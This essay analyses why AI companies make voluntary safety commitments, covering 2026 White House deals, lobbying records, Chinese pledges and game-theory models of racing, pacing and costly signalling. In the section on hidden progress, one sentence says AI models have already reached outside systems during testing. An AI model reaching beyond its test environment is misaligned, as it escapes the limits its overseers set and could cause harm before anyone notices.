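In October the administration set up a task force to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology at its first official meeting. Sacks, a prominent sceptic of the companies' warnings, co-chairs that council, so he will help evaluate those warnings.

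On 3 December the task force met the signatories and announced dates for their commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

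These deadlines are some evidence that the commitments are not purely symbolic. The original text had none, and companies that wanted only the publicity of appearing with the president had little reason to accept dates they could publicly miss. A company could still formally meet the requirements by renaming an existing team and hiring a sympathetic auditor. The auditors' access and any product changes that result from their findings will be more informative than whether the companies meet the deadlines.

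If the companies hoped to end the demand for legislation, they had not succeeded by late October. Crowell & Moring describes new California laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, safety audits in Illinois, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that shares many of the agreement's principles. The pre-emption model can explain why the promise was nonetheless modest, because Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "HOAX" and the companies therefore had little to fear from the White House, whatever Congress and the states might do.

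### The lobbying record

Lobbying tests the strategic view better than speeches do, because it shows what companies wanted when lawmakers were considering a binding rule. The European Union's AI Act was an early case. According to documents that *TIME* published in June 2023, OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI wanted to keep general-purpose models out of the Act's strictest category. When the documents came out, Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for a similar outcome. In November 2023, after lobbying by the French developer Mistral, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the makers of such models.

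The final EU AI Act kept binding duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including evaluations, adversarial testing, cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. Many of these duties resemble what OpenAI, Google and Microsoft promised the White House in July 2023.

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols, hire auditors and accept liability for some disasters if their models cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill in the summer of 2024, shortly after promising at the Seoul summit to write safety frameworks. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied to OpenAI that he was asking large developers to do what they had already committed to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

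A company that promises to do something and then opposes a law requiring it evidently values the freedom to stop. The promise may still have been sincere. SB 1047 included penalties and liability that the Seoul commitments didn't, and a company can reasonably object to a badly drafted rule or a different rule in every state.

The companies' later records differ considerably:

- **OpenAI** proposed in March 2025 that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws, which is pre-emption almost exactly as Maxwell and colleagues modelled it. It later asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a federal safety agreement. By September 2026, according to AI Central, it had reversed its opposition to California's safety bills.
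- **Anthropic** asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and endorsed SB 53, the narrower law that California passed that year.
- **Meta** refused to sign the European code of practice in 2025, and set up political committees to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.
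- **Google** signed the European code despite publicly worrying that European rules would slow AI down.
- **xAI** signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Musk had supported SB 1047, though he called it a "tough call".

Political spending shows a similar split. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million pledged. The network opposes state rules it considers burdensome, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation doesn't simply reflect OpenAI's policy, but he also signed the Joint Commitment on the company's behalf. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

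The idea that firms make safety commitments to pre-empt regulation fits Meta's record and OpenAI's record up to 2025 fairly well. It fits Anthropic's less well, since the company supported a binding state law and spent money to elect people who might pass more such laws.

### Why a company might ask for binding law

Anthropic's defenders can object that a firm trying to avoid legislation would be unlikely to ask for it. This counts against the claim that the firm makes commitments to pre-empt legislation, but a company can have other strategic reasons to want a law. It may already comply when its competitors don't, or it may want a mild federal law that overrides stricter state ones.

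A company can also ask for a law that it doesn't expect to get. Trump opposed new AI rules, so the calls for federal regulation in September 2026 were unlikely to lead quickly to a law, and the companies risked little by making them. The kind of oversight they requested also matters. Conrad Stosz, former head of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in the Associated Press report that the companies weren't asking for more oversight by that agency, which already tests some of their models. They wanted to set the terms of the audits and choose the evaluators themselves. Stosz now works for an evaluation lab, which could benefit from stricter standards.

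Support for a specific bill that might pass is more persuasive. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the bill's text was public, it carried penalties, and the governor had not yet signed it. Anthropic said the bill formalised what it and other frontier developers already did, so the extra cost was probably small, and Anthropic may also have wanted to burden less careful rivals. But the bill would also make it harder for Anthropic to abandon those practices later, which a company that only wanted to look cautious for a while should have tried to avoid.

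If the companies issued their warnings to win over officials, the results have been poor. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has called their safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors, according to AI Central, and his agency disclosed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic the day after the White House ceremony. Private plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow development. The companies may still have had a strategy that failed, but a firm interested only in official favour had safer choices, such as agreeing with Trump.

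### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Chinese companies have made similar promises under a government with much more direct influence over them. In December 2024, seventeen firms, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found that the language was similar to the Seoul text and sometimes identical. The companies promised to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up internal structures for security. Only one of the seventeen, Zhipu.ai, had signed at Seoul.

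The Chinese text has more detail on securing data and infrastructure, and it specifically addresses open-source projects. But it sets no red lines like the Seoul thresholds. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The Joint Commitment, which American companies signed with a president who wanted to press ahead with AI, has no red lines either. In both cases the companies promised about as much as the government appeared to want.

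Pre-emption is a poor explanation for the Chinese promises. The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, and an industry alliance that the ministry guides led the effort. Working groups of the same alliance produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became a foundation for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that pattern holds, a Chinese company that signs a voluntary pledge should expect it to lead to a law. Signing early may give the company some influence over the rules and show officials that it is cooperative, while refusing could damage its relationship with a ministry whose support it needs.

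## The view that firms commit to keep partners cooperating

A company may accept a safety measure it thinks is useless if a partner it depends on won't work with it otherwise. For example, a cloud provider might refuse to host a model without an outside audit because its insurer insists on one. The developer would then pay for the audit even if nobody involved expected it to find anything.

On this view, what a company promises depends on what its partner could do instead. Economists call this a participation condition: each side must do at least as well inside the arrangement as outside it. Let V be what the partner gains from cooperating and A the value of its best alternative. The partner stays only if

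V ≥ A.

Suppose a government agency would gain 6 from working with a developer that skips an audit, 9 if the developer undergoes the audit, and 8 from turning to a rival. The agency will choose the rival unless the developer agrees to the audit. If the developer values the agency's cooperation at 10 and loses 3 by undergoing the audit, it gains 7 by agreeing, even though it expects no reduction in risk. It would accept any demand that made it lose up to 10.

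If the value of the rival's offer fell to 5, the agency would stay with or without the audit, so the developer could refuse it, even though its model would be just as dangerous as before. On this view, companies will therefore make concessions to partners who can easily leave, and withdraw them when those partners run out of alternatives.

### Governments, rivals and coalitions

China's industry ministry probably had this kind of leverage over the seventeen companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024. This is an inference from who organised the pledge, since no threat is known. The deadlines that American companies accepted under the Joint Commitment may be a milder example. Officials may have wanted these deadlines in return for continuing to rely on voluntary measures, although the companies could have suggested them.

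Competing AI companies can also be partners. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran a pilot exercise in which they tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the exercise as an example of cross-testing, which can reveal problems that a company overlooks in its own models. Letting a competitor search for flaws is uncomfortable, and either company would have less reason to allow it if the other stopped.

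The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, is a coalition of this kind. Its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March of that year it announced that they had agreed to share information with each other. If one member read the others' reports but contributed none, the others might soon send less. But the Forum has published very little about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell whether members make their disclosures conditional on what others contribute.

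Competition law complicates all such arrangements. If several developers agreed to pause whenever a model crossed a danger threshold, a regulator might treat the pact as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating on safety, even when the fear is unfounded. He wants the United States to create legal protection for such cooperation. Without it, companies that are afraid to sign a contract with each other may instead make separate public safety commitments and hope that their rivals match them.

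### Conditional cooperation in the laboratory

A conditional cooperator is someone who cooperates as long as enough others do. Economists study this behaviour with the public goods game. In a typical version, four players each have 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token while the group gains. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything gets 44.

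A player who contributes little might be selfish or expect the others to contribute little. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated these explanations by asking people how their contribution would depend on what others contributed. The subjects played only once, so they couldn't use generosity to earn better treatment in later rounds.

About a third of the participants were free riders, who contributed nothing regardless of what the others did. Half were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did. Many people evidently want to match others' efforts even when they can't profit from it later.

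A few free riders can still cause a group of conditional cooperators to contribute less. Suppose three players start by contributing 20 tokens each and a fourth always contributes nothing. In each later round, each of the three matches the average contribution of the other three players. Their contributions fall to 13.3, then 8.9, then 5.9, even though none of them has become more selfish. If AI developers behave like this, one company that ignores safety could lead several others to cut back on it.

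Unlike the subjects in these experiments, a company has shareholders and deals with the same rivals for years. It may match a competitor's restraint out of a sense of fairness, as some of the subjects do, or because it expects the competitor to retaliate if it doesn't.

### When repetition makes cooperation pay

Retaliation can sustain cooperation even between companies that care only about profit. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. For AI developers, cooperating might mean completing a long set of safety tests before each release, and defecting might mean skipping them.

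The usual letters for the payoffs are:

- **T**, the temptation, for defecting while the other player cooperates;
- **R**, the reward, for each player when both cooperate;
- **P**, the punishment, for each player when both defect;
- **S**, the sucker's payoff, for cooperating while the other player defects.

These are payoffs in a game, so R and P don't have the meanings they had in the decision rule. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S.

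If the two companies meet only once, both defect. If they expect to keep meeting, each can play a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. The discount factor δ is the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. It is lower for a company that is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end.

Permanent cooperation is worth R/(1−δ). Defecting brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

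δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, to sustain cooperation. At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 9, so the companies keep testing. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so they stop testing.

By this reasoning, an agreement between AI companies could break down if T rose or δ fell. T would rise if a breakthrough let one company seize a large market by moving first. At T = 9, δ would have to be at least 0.75 for the agreement to hold. δ would fall if companies came to believe that the first to build some very powerful system would win for good, because there might be no later rounds in which to retaliate. The companies could then abandon measures they had kept up for years without changing their minds about the danger.

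### Distrust and the assurance game

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a company prefers to cooperate if its rival does, and defects only out of fear of cooperating alone. Suppose each company gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3. A company that trusts its rival to cooperate then does better by cooperating too, since it gets 5 instead of 3.

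Suppose a company believes its rival will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating has an expected value of 5p and defecting has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p), so the company should cooperate if p is more than 0.5. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, no amount of trust is enough to justify cooperating, because a company that is certain its rival will cooperate still earns more by defecting.

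Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used this kind of calculation to work out what would make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They identified five factors:

- more trust that the other company will cooperate;
- a bigger gain when both cooperate;
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone;
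- a smaller gain from exploiting a company that cooperates;
- a worse outcome when neither cooperates.

Small changes in payoffs can greatly reduce how confident a company must be that its rival will cooperate. In the assurance game above, if a company that cooperates alone gets 1 instead of nothing, perhaps because some customers pay extra for a safer product, it needs to be only 33% confident instead of 50%. Lowering the payoff for mutual defection from 2 to 1 has the same effect. A frightening accident could lower that payoff by showing companies how much a careless race might harm them.

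Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a company can gain more by exploiting a rival that is only slightly ahead or behind. To deal with one version of this problem, OpenAI promised in 2018 to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project if it came close to building artificial general intelligence first. That would make losing the race less harmful, though OpenAI would have to agree that the other project deserved its help.

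Askell and colleagues point out that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game, because the prospect of retaliation makes cheating less attractive and trust starts to matter. They also acknowledge that real companies can cooperate to different degrees, neglect safety unintentionally, or disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. A grim trigger would be dangerous in such cases, because one misunderstanding could end cooperation permanently.

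### A race with optional promises

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used game theory to ask whether voluntary promises could help in a race for a large prize. In their model, a careful company pays for safety precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless company skips them and moves at a higher speed, s, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

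When the race is short and the prize is large, private and collective interests conflict if the probability of disaster is between

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

If carelessness makes a company 50% faster, s is 1.5 and the conflict zone runs from about 0.33 to 0.78. Within that zone, the companies would be better off if they were all careful, but imitation leads most of them to be careless. Outside it, they do what is best for them as a group, which is to take the risk below 0.33 and to be careful above 0.78.

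The reason is in the payoffs. They are given here as averages per round for a race of 100 rounds with a prize of 10,000, using the paper's values for smaller costs and benefits.

| Outcome for a company | Disaster risk of 0.6 | Disaster risk of 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Careful, with a careful rival | 51 | 51 |
| Careless, with a careful rival | 61 | 46 |
| Careless, with a careless rival | 31 | 23 |
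| Careful, with a careless rival | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At a risk of 0.6, companies face a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns more by being careless even if its rival is careful. At 0.7, they face an assurance game. Each would rather be careful if its rival is, but would lose so much by being careful alone that it needs to be about 81% sure the rival will be careful too. So in the lower part of the conflict zone, companies need a penalty or a reward to be careful, while in the upper part a trustworthy assurance that the rival will be careful could be enough.

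Han and colleagues then let companies promise each other that they will be careful. A promise takes effect only if both sides make it, and a company that breaks it suffers a penalty that slows it down. A company that refuses to promise can be careless without penalty.

In the lower part of the conflict zone, the most successful strategy is a strict form of conditional cooperation. A company using it promises to be careful and keeps its word with any rival that makes the same promise. It is careless towards rivals that refuse, so refusing gives them no advantage over it, and it punishes those that promise and then cheat. At higher levels of risk, companies that are careful without any promise do best.

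The researchers compared this with punishing all careless companies, whether or not they had promised anything. When punishment was effective and barely slowed the punisher, the blanket approach also discouraged risk-taking when the risk was low and companies would have been better off taking it. When punishment was less efficient, voluntary promises reduced carelessness in the conflict zone more than punishment alone did. But some companies that broke their promises persisted if punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the offender. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties.

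These results depend on who bears the damage. In the model, a disaster destroys only the careless company's gains, so the "collective" interest includes only the developers' interests. If an AI system helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would be outsiders. Counting their losses would make carelessness undesirable at much lower probabilities of disaster and make letting companies opt out far less attractive.

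Firms in the model also face penalties for breaking their promises, unlike the companies that made promises to the White House in 2023. The model therefore supports something closer to a contract than a pledge, and a contract between competitors may raise the antitrust problem.

The structure of the industry could also matter. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) extended an earlier model of the race to networks in which a few companies have many more connections than the rest. Careless behaviour was less common in these networks than in those where all companies were equally connected. This suggests that governments could concentrate on a few influential companies, although the simulations used at least 100 players, and far fewer companies compete at the frontier of AI.

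### Racing and pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on companies to "pace the frontier", or slow AI development so that safety research and institutions can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined whether two companies that care only about profit would do this without a government making them.

Each company in the model chooses a development speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, its maximum. Safety improves at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. If the more advanced company's capability exceeds what current safety methods can handle, both companies face a risk of disaster, and the risk may grow as that gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

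Here each company has a direct financial interest in the other's caution. In the race described by Han and colleagues, by contrast, a careful company loses the prize to a careless rival but doesn't suffer from the rival's disaster.

A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. If both companies race, they develop at full speed forever. Under the pacing strategy, the company that is behind develops at full speed, and the leader eventually waits for it to catch up. Once they are level, both wait for safety to catch up if necessary, then advance at speed g.

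The companies may prefer to pace together even if they place no value on anyone else's safety. Racing together makes their profits grow faster than pacing together, by (1 − g)(α − β). Racing also exposes them to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger as the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. Starting level and at the limit of safety, joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

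effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the effective hazard must be at least 0.5, and it is 0.9. At the paper's discount rate, each company's future profits are worth 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and about 0.34 if both race.

That comparison shows which outcome the companies would choose together. Each company makes its own decision, however, so Fudenberg and Koh also work out which strategies are equilibria, meaning that neither company could gain by changing its strategy alone. There are two cutoffs:

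| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and the companies cannot sustain permanent pacing from a level start |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, but racing is not |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the comparison of payoffs because a company that starts level with its rival and races can always secure at least what it would get if both raced, so it will not pace for less. The upper cutoff is higher because a company that slows down alone gives up some of its own growth while its rival keeps advancing.

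In the middle region, the result depends on what each company expects of the other. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off if both paced. But if a company with a small lead slows down briefly while its rival keeps racing, its future profits are worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore races, though it would pace if it expected its rival to do the same.

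The threat of a race can also keep companies to an agreement. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the companies can sustain pacing whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much to each of them as joint racing. They do this with a grim trigger, meaning that any departure from pacing starts a permanent race. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less growth to stay within safe limits.

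However, pacing may not be possible if capability is already far beyond what safety methods can handle. The leader may then prefer to keep racing, because waiting would mean forgoing growth for a long time while the danger continued. So an agreement that would have worked early in the race can come too late.

### What happens when companies hide their progress

Companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they have released, so a company that has promised to slow down could cheat by racing in secret. If it does this for a period L before releasing the result, it gains a lead of (1 − g)L over a rival that has kept its promise. The rival can retaliate once it finds out, but it can't undo the lead.

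Fudenberg and Koh find that below the lower cutoff, companies won't pace however quickly they can detect cheating. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, companies can keep pacing however long detection takes. Between the cutoffs, provided the hazard itself always stays below the upper one, pacing works only if the delay in detection is short enough.

In the same example, the formula gives a longest workable delay of about 0.61 units of time if the hazard is constant at 0.9, but only about 0.09 if it is constant at 0.6. Companies that fear the danger less need to see much more of each other's work, because the danger itself does less to discourage cheating.

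A company could therefore benefit from letting outsiders see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company, could shorten or remove the delay. A company might invite them in even if it didn't expect them to find dangers its own staff had missed, because its rivals would otherwise suspect it of racing and speed up themselves.

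The model probably understates the case for openness, because it leaves out any risk from a hidden system before its release. AI models have already reached outside systems during testing, so a secret race could cause a disaster before anyone had a chance to retaliate.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Speaking for himself, the adviser who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy says he doesn't think the current race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by one developer as an opportunity, not a warning. He also doubts that a voluntary pause across the industry is plausible.

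His point about lagging companies doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because each player in that game would also take advantage of a rival that stopped alone. To reject the comparison, he needs the stronger claim that some companies would rather have everyone race than have everyone slow down.

That claim is plausible. A company might think that the danger is small, or that a general pause would leave it stuck in third place. In the repeated game, R would then be lower than P. If T is 5, R is 1 and P is 2, δ would have to be at least 1.33, but it can't be more than 1, so no amount of patience or retaliation would persuade such a company to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy partly addresses this problem by letting companies that are behind catch up while the leader waits, but the leader has to be willing to give up its advantage.

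If the adviser is right, fear of losing a rival's cooperation can't explain much of what frontier developers do, because there is little cooperation to lose. He has an interest in this conclusion, since it helps justify removing a pause pledge he considered a mistake. But it is also awkward for his company, because Amodei's later call to pace the frontier makes sense only if enough rivals would agree to slow down under some conditions.

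The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support for the idea in September 2026. That is some evidence that they would prefer a slower race, although a company that preferred to race could easily have said the same thing. The adviser had acknowledged that the situation might change, so the two positions aren't strictly contradictory.

His argument also applies only to rivals. Even when no competitor is willing to slow down, a company can still need a government's goodwill or access to information that coalition members share. The need to keep such partners could explain why a company accepts an audit or reports its incidents, even if it can't explain a pause.

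### Restraint by companies that want only profit

Companies in these models restrain themselves without caring about the public, so seeing two developers slow down doesn't show that either is altruistic.

The two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's model also separate two selfish reasons for slowing down. Above the upper cutoff, the danger to a leader's own profits is so great that it gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, which counts as sincere adoption. Between the cutoffs, the leader slows down only if its rival does too, which is partner retention.

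Racing is equally hard to interpret. A company that is very worried about disaster may still race if it expects everyone else to and thinks stopping alone would achieve little. It could be in an assurance game with rivals who share its worry and are waiting for a reason to trust one another.

Askell and colleagues treated companies as purely profit-seeking to study a bad case, not because they found this realistic. They thought that the people who run and work for AI companies also care about how their products affect others, and that this would usually favour caution. They also warned that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a company that believes its rivals care only about money has less reason to expect them to keep a promise and less reason to keep its own.

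## When a safety measure reveals a firm's motives

A company that cares about safety will often want to prove it, so that regulators relax and rivals trust it enough to slow down too. Saying so doesn't help much, because an indifferent company can say the same thing. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true. To convince anyone, the careful company has to do something that an indifferent one wouldn't find worth copying.

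### Spence's model

The economist Michael Spence worked out this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can't tell able applicants from less able ones, and education doesn't make anyone better at the job. Education can still help employers choose, as long as able people find it easier to get.

In Spence's example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1. Each unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, the education needed for the higher wage costs an able worker 0.75 and a less able worker 1.5. Since the raise is only 1, only able workers get the education, and employers are right to pay educated workers more.

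An AI company could use a delayed release in the same way. Suppose outsiders can't see whether a company is careful or indifferent, and convincing them that it is careful is worth 100. Each month of delay costs a careful company 10 and an indifferent one 30. If outsiders believe any company that waits long enough, the net gains from waiting are:

| Length of delay | Careful company | Indifferent company |
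|---|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 90 | 70 |
| 3 months | 70 | 10 |
| 4 months | 60 | −20 |
| 10 months | 0 | −200 |
| 11 months | −10 | −230 |

An indifferent company gains by copying any delay shorter than 100 ÷ 30, or about 3.3 months. A careful company will accept a delay of up to 100 ÷ 10, or 10 months. So a delay distinguishes the two only if it is longer than about 3.3 months and no longer than 10. Economists call this a separating outcome, because different kinds of company act differently. A careful company would choose a delay near the short end of that range, such as four months, because it gains nothing by waiting longer.

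If outsiders were satisfied with a one-month delay, both kinds of company would wait. This is a pooling outcome, in which outsiders can't tell the two kinds apart. They would eventually notice this and stop treating the wait as proof. If half of all companies are careful, waiting might be worth 50 instead of 100. An indifferent company would still gain 20 by waiting a month, because releasing at once would mark it as careless. With a two-month delay, only some indifferent companies would wait, because the reward would fall below their cost of 60 if too many did.

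### Why a delay might cost one company more

Waiting a month loses both companies roughly the same sales, but the careful company's net loss is smaller because it spends the time testing and values the resulting reduction in risk. Suppose each company loses 30 in sales and the careful one values the reduction in risk at 20. Its net loss is 10, while the indifferent company's is 30. In the decision rule, R is 20 for the careful company and zero for the indifferent one.

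How a company uses a delay therefore matters as much as how long the delay lasts. A delay that reduces no risk costs both companies 30 a month, so observers can't use it to tell them apart.

The careful company in this example would not wait without an audience, because it would lose 10 a month. Its delay therefore counts as strategic signalling, even though it cares about the danger. A separating delay shows that a company values safety more than its imitators do, but not that it would have waited for safety alone, which would require an R of at least 30 a month.

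The cost of delay also changes over time. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued in June 2026 that developers have only a few months after release before competition reduces their margins (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each week of delay uses up part of that period, so a short delay is expensive, but a company can't lose more on one model than the whole period is worth. If the period is worth 90 and outsiders' trust is worth 100, an indifferent company will copy a delay of any length.

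An indifferent company may also value that trust more. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find a version of this problem between countries. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government would gain more from calming its adversaries than a restrained one would, because it could exploit its advantage later. It would therefore accept any up-front sacrifice that a restrained government would accept.

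The same could happen with companies. Suppose trust is worth 350 to an indifferent company, which plans to cut corners once regulators stop watching, and still 100 to a careful one. The indifferent company would copy delays of up to 11.7 months, which is longer than the careful company would accept, so no delay could distinguish the two.

### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists classify costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes the amount. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished tying hands, where a leader creates a penalty for backing down later, from sunk costs, such as money spent mobilising troops. Kai Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs in 2021.

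In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Promising publicly to test every model |
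| Sunk cost | Immediately | None | Building a test facility |
| Instalment cost | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Signing a contract for yearly audits that the company can't cancel |
| Reducible cost | Immediately | The sender can recover some of the cost | Paying a deposit that the company loses if it breaks a promise |

Publishing a frontier safety framework binds a company only if someone will punish it for breaking its own rules. The document is easy to write, so without that threat it is little evidence that the company intends to follow it. The Seoul signatories kept the right to change their approach as long as they explained why, which makes it easier to back out.

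When a company faces a real threat of punishment for breaking a promise, tying its hands with one has an advantage over delay. A company that expects to keep its promise loses almost nothing by making it, while a long delay is expensive even for a careful company.

But the punishment has to outweigh what the company would gain by breaking its word, and that gain can grow. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They are writing about governments, but AI companies could face it too. A scandal that would cost a company $200 million might stop it from releasing an unsafe model worth $100 million today, but it wouldn't stop the company from releasing one worth $1 billion in three years.

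A single audit is a sunk cost, which may reveal something about the company but doesn't stop it from behaving differently afterwards. A binding contract for yearly audits is an instalment cost. Anthropic can't recover what it spent developing its classifiers, and they use extra computing for as long as they run. That running cost resembles an instalment, except that the company could end it by switching the classifiers off.

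Holding back a model is similar. CSET classified one such delay as an instalment cost, but Patell and Guest define instalment costs as ones that the sender will incur whatever it does later. A company can end a voluntary delay at any time, so it makes more sense to treat the delay as a series of sunk costs. Each month of waiting is evidence of what the company has already given up, but doesn't guarantee that it will wait another month.

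Reducible costs are the least familiar kind in AI policy. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can examine. The research is expensive at first but may save money later, perhaps by making faults easier to fix. But if a company indifferent to safety would save just as much, the investment makes business sense either way and doesn't reveal whether a firm cares about safety.

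Patell and Guest discuss a clearer case, in which a government places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. A developer could back a pause pledge in the same way. It would then have a financial reason to keep the pledge even if the public lost interest, but only if the deposit exceeded the profit from breaking the pledge.

A single decision can combine several kinds of cost. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap* notes that the card ran to 244 pages. Writing it was a sunk cost, while withholding the model meant giving up sales for as long as the decision stood. But Anthropic gave selected technology partners access, which may have recovered some of the lost revenue.

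### The delay of the first Claude

The CSET paper's best-known case study is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two companies that had gone beyond public statements. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, while Anthropic kept Claude from the public until another company released a similarly capable product. They argued that Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to set off, and that it did so to promote better industry norms, not to gain market share later.

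Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November, according to NDTV. He said Anthropic held the model back because it feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. It released Claude in March 2023, after the race had started anyway. Amodei thinks the delay "probably" gained the world a few months and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

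If Anthropic knew it was giving up that lead, the delay is strong evidence that its leaders cared about the danger of a race. But the loss is much clearer in hindsight. In 2022 nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be, and ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI. Only the loss Anthropic expected when it decided to wait is evidence of its motives. Amodei recalls that the company "could see the power of the models", which suggests it knew it had something valuable, although a powerful model doesn't always become a popular product.

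A less altruistic company might also have waited. It might have thought the model unreliable and feared embarrassment, or preferred to spend its limited computing power on research. It might have wanted a competitor to find out whether customers would pay for a chatbot.

Anthropic may also have delayed the release to keep its partners engaged. Researchers founded the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI in a dispute with its executives, and it promised to put safety first. A hurried release could have put off the staff and investors whom that promise had attracted.

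The end of the delay also doesn't show why Anthropic waited. If it wanted to prevent a race, it had little reason to keep waiting once the race had begun. A conditional cooperator would also have released its model then, as would a company that had been waiting for someone else to test the market.

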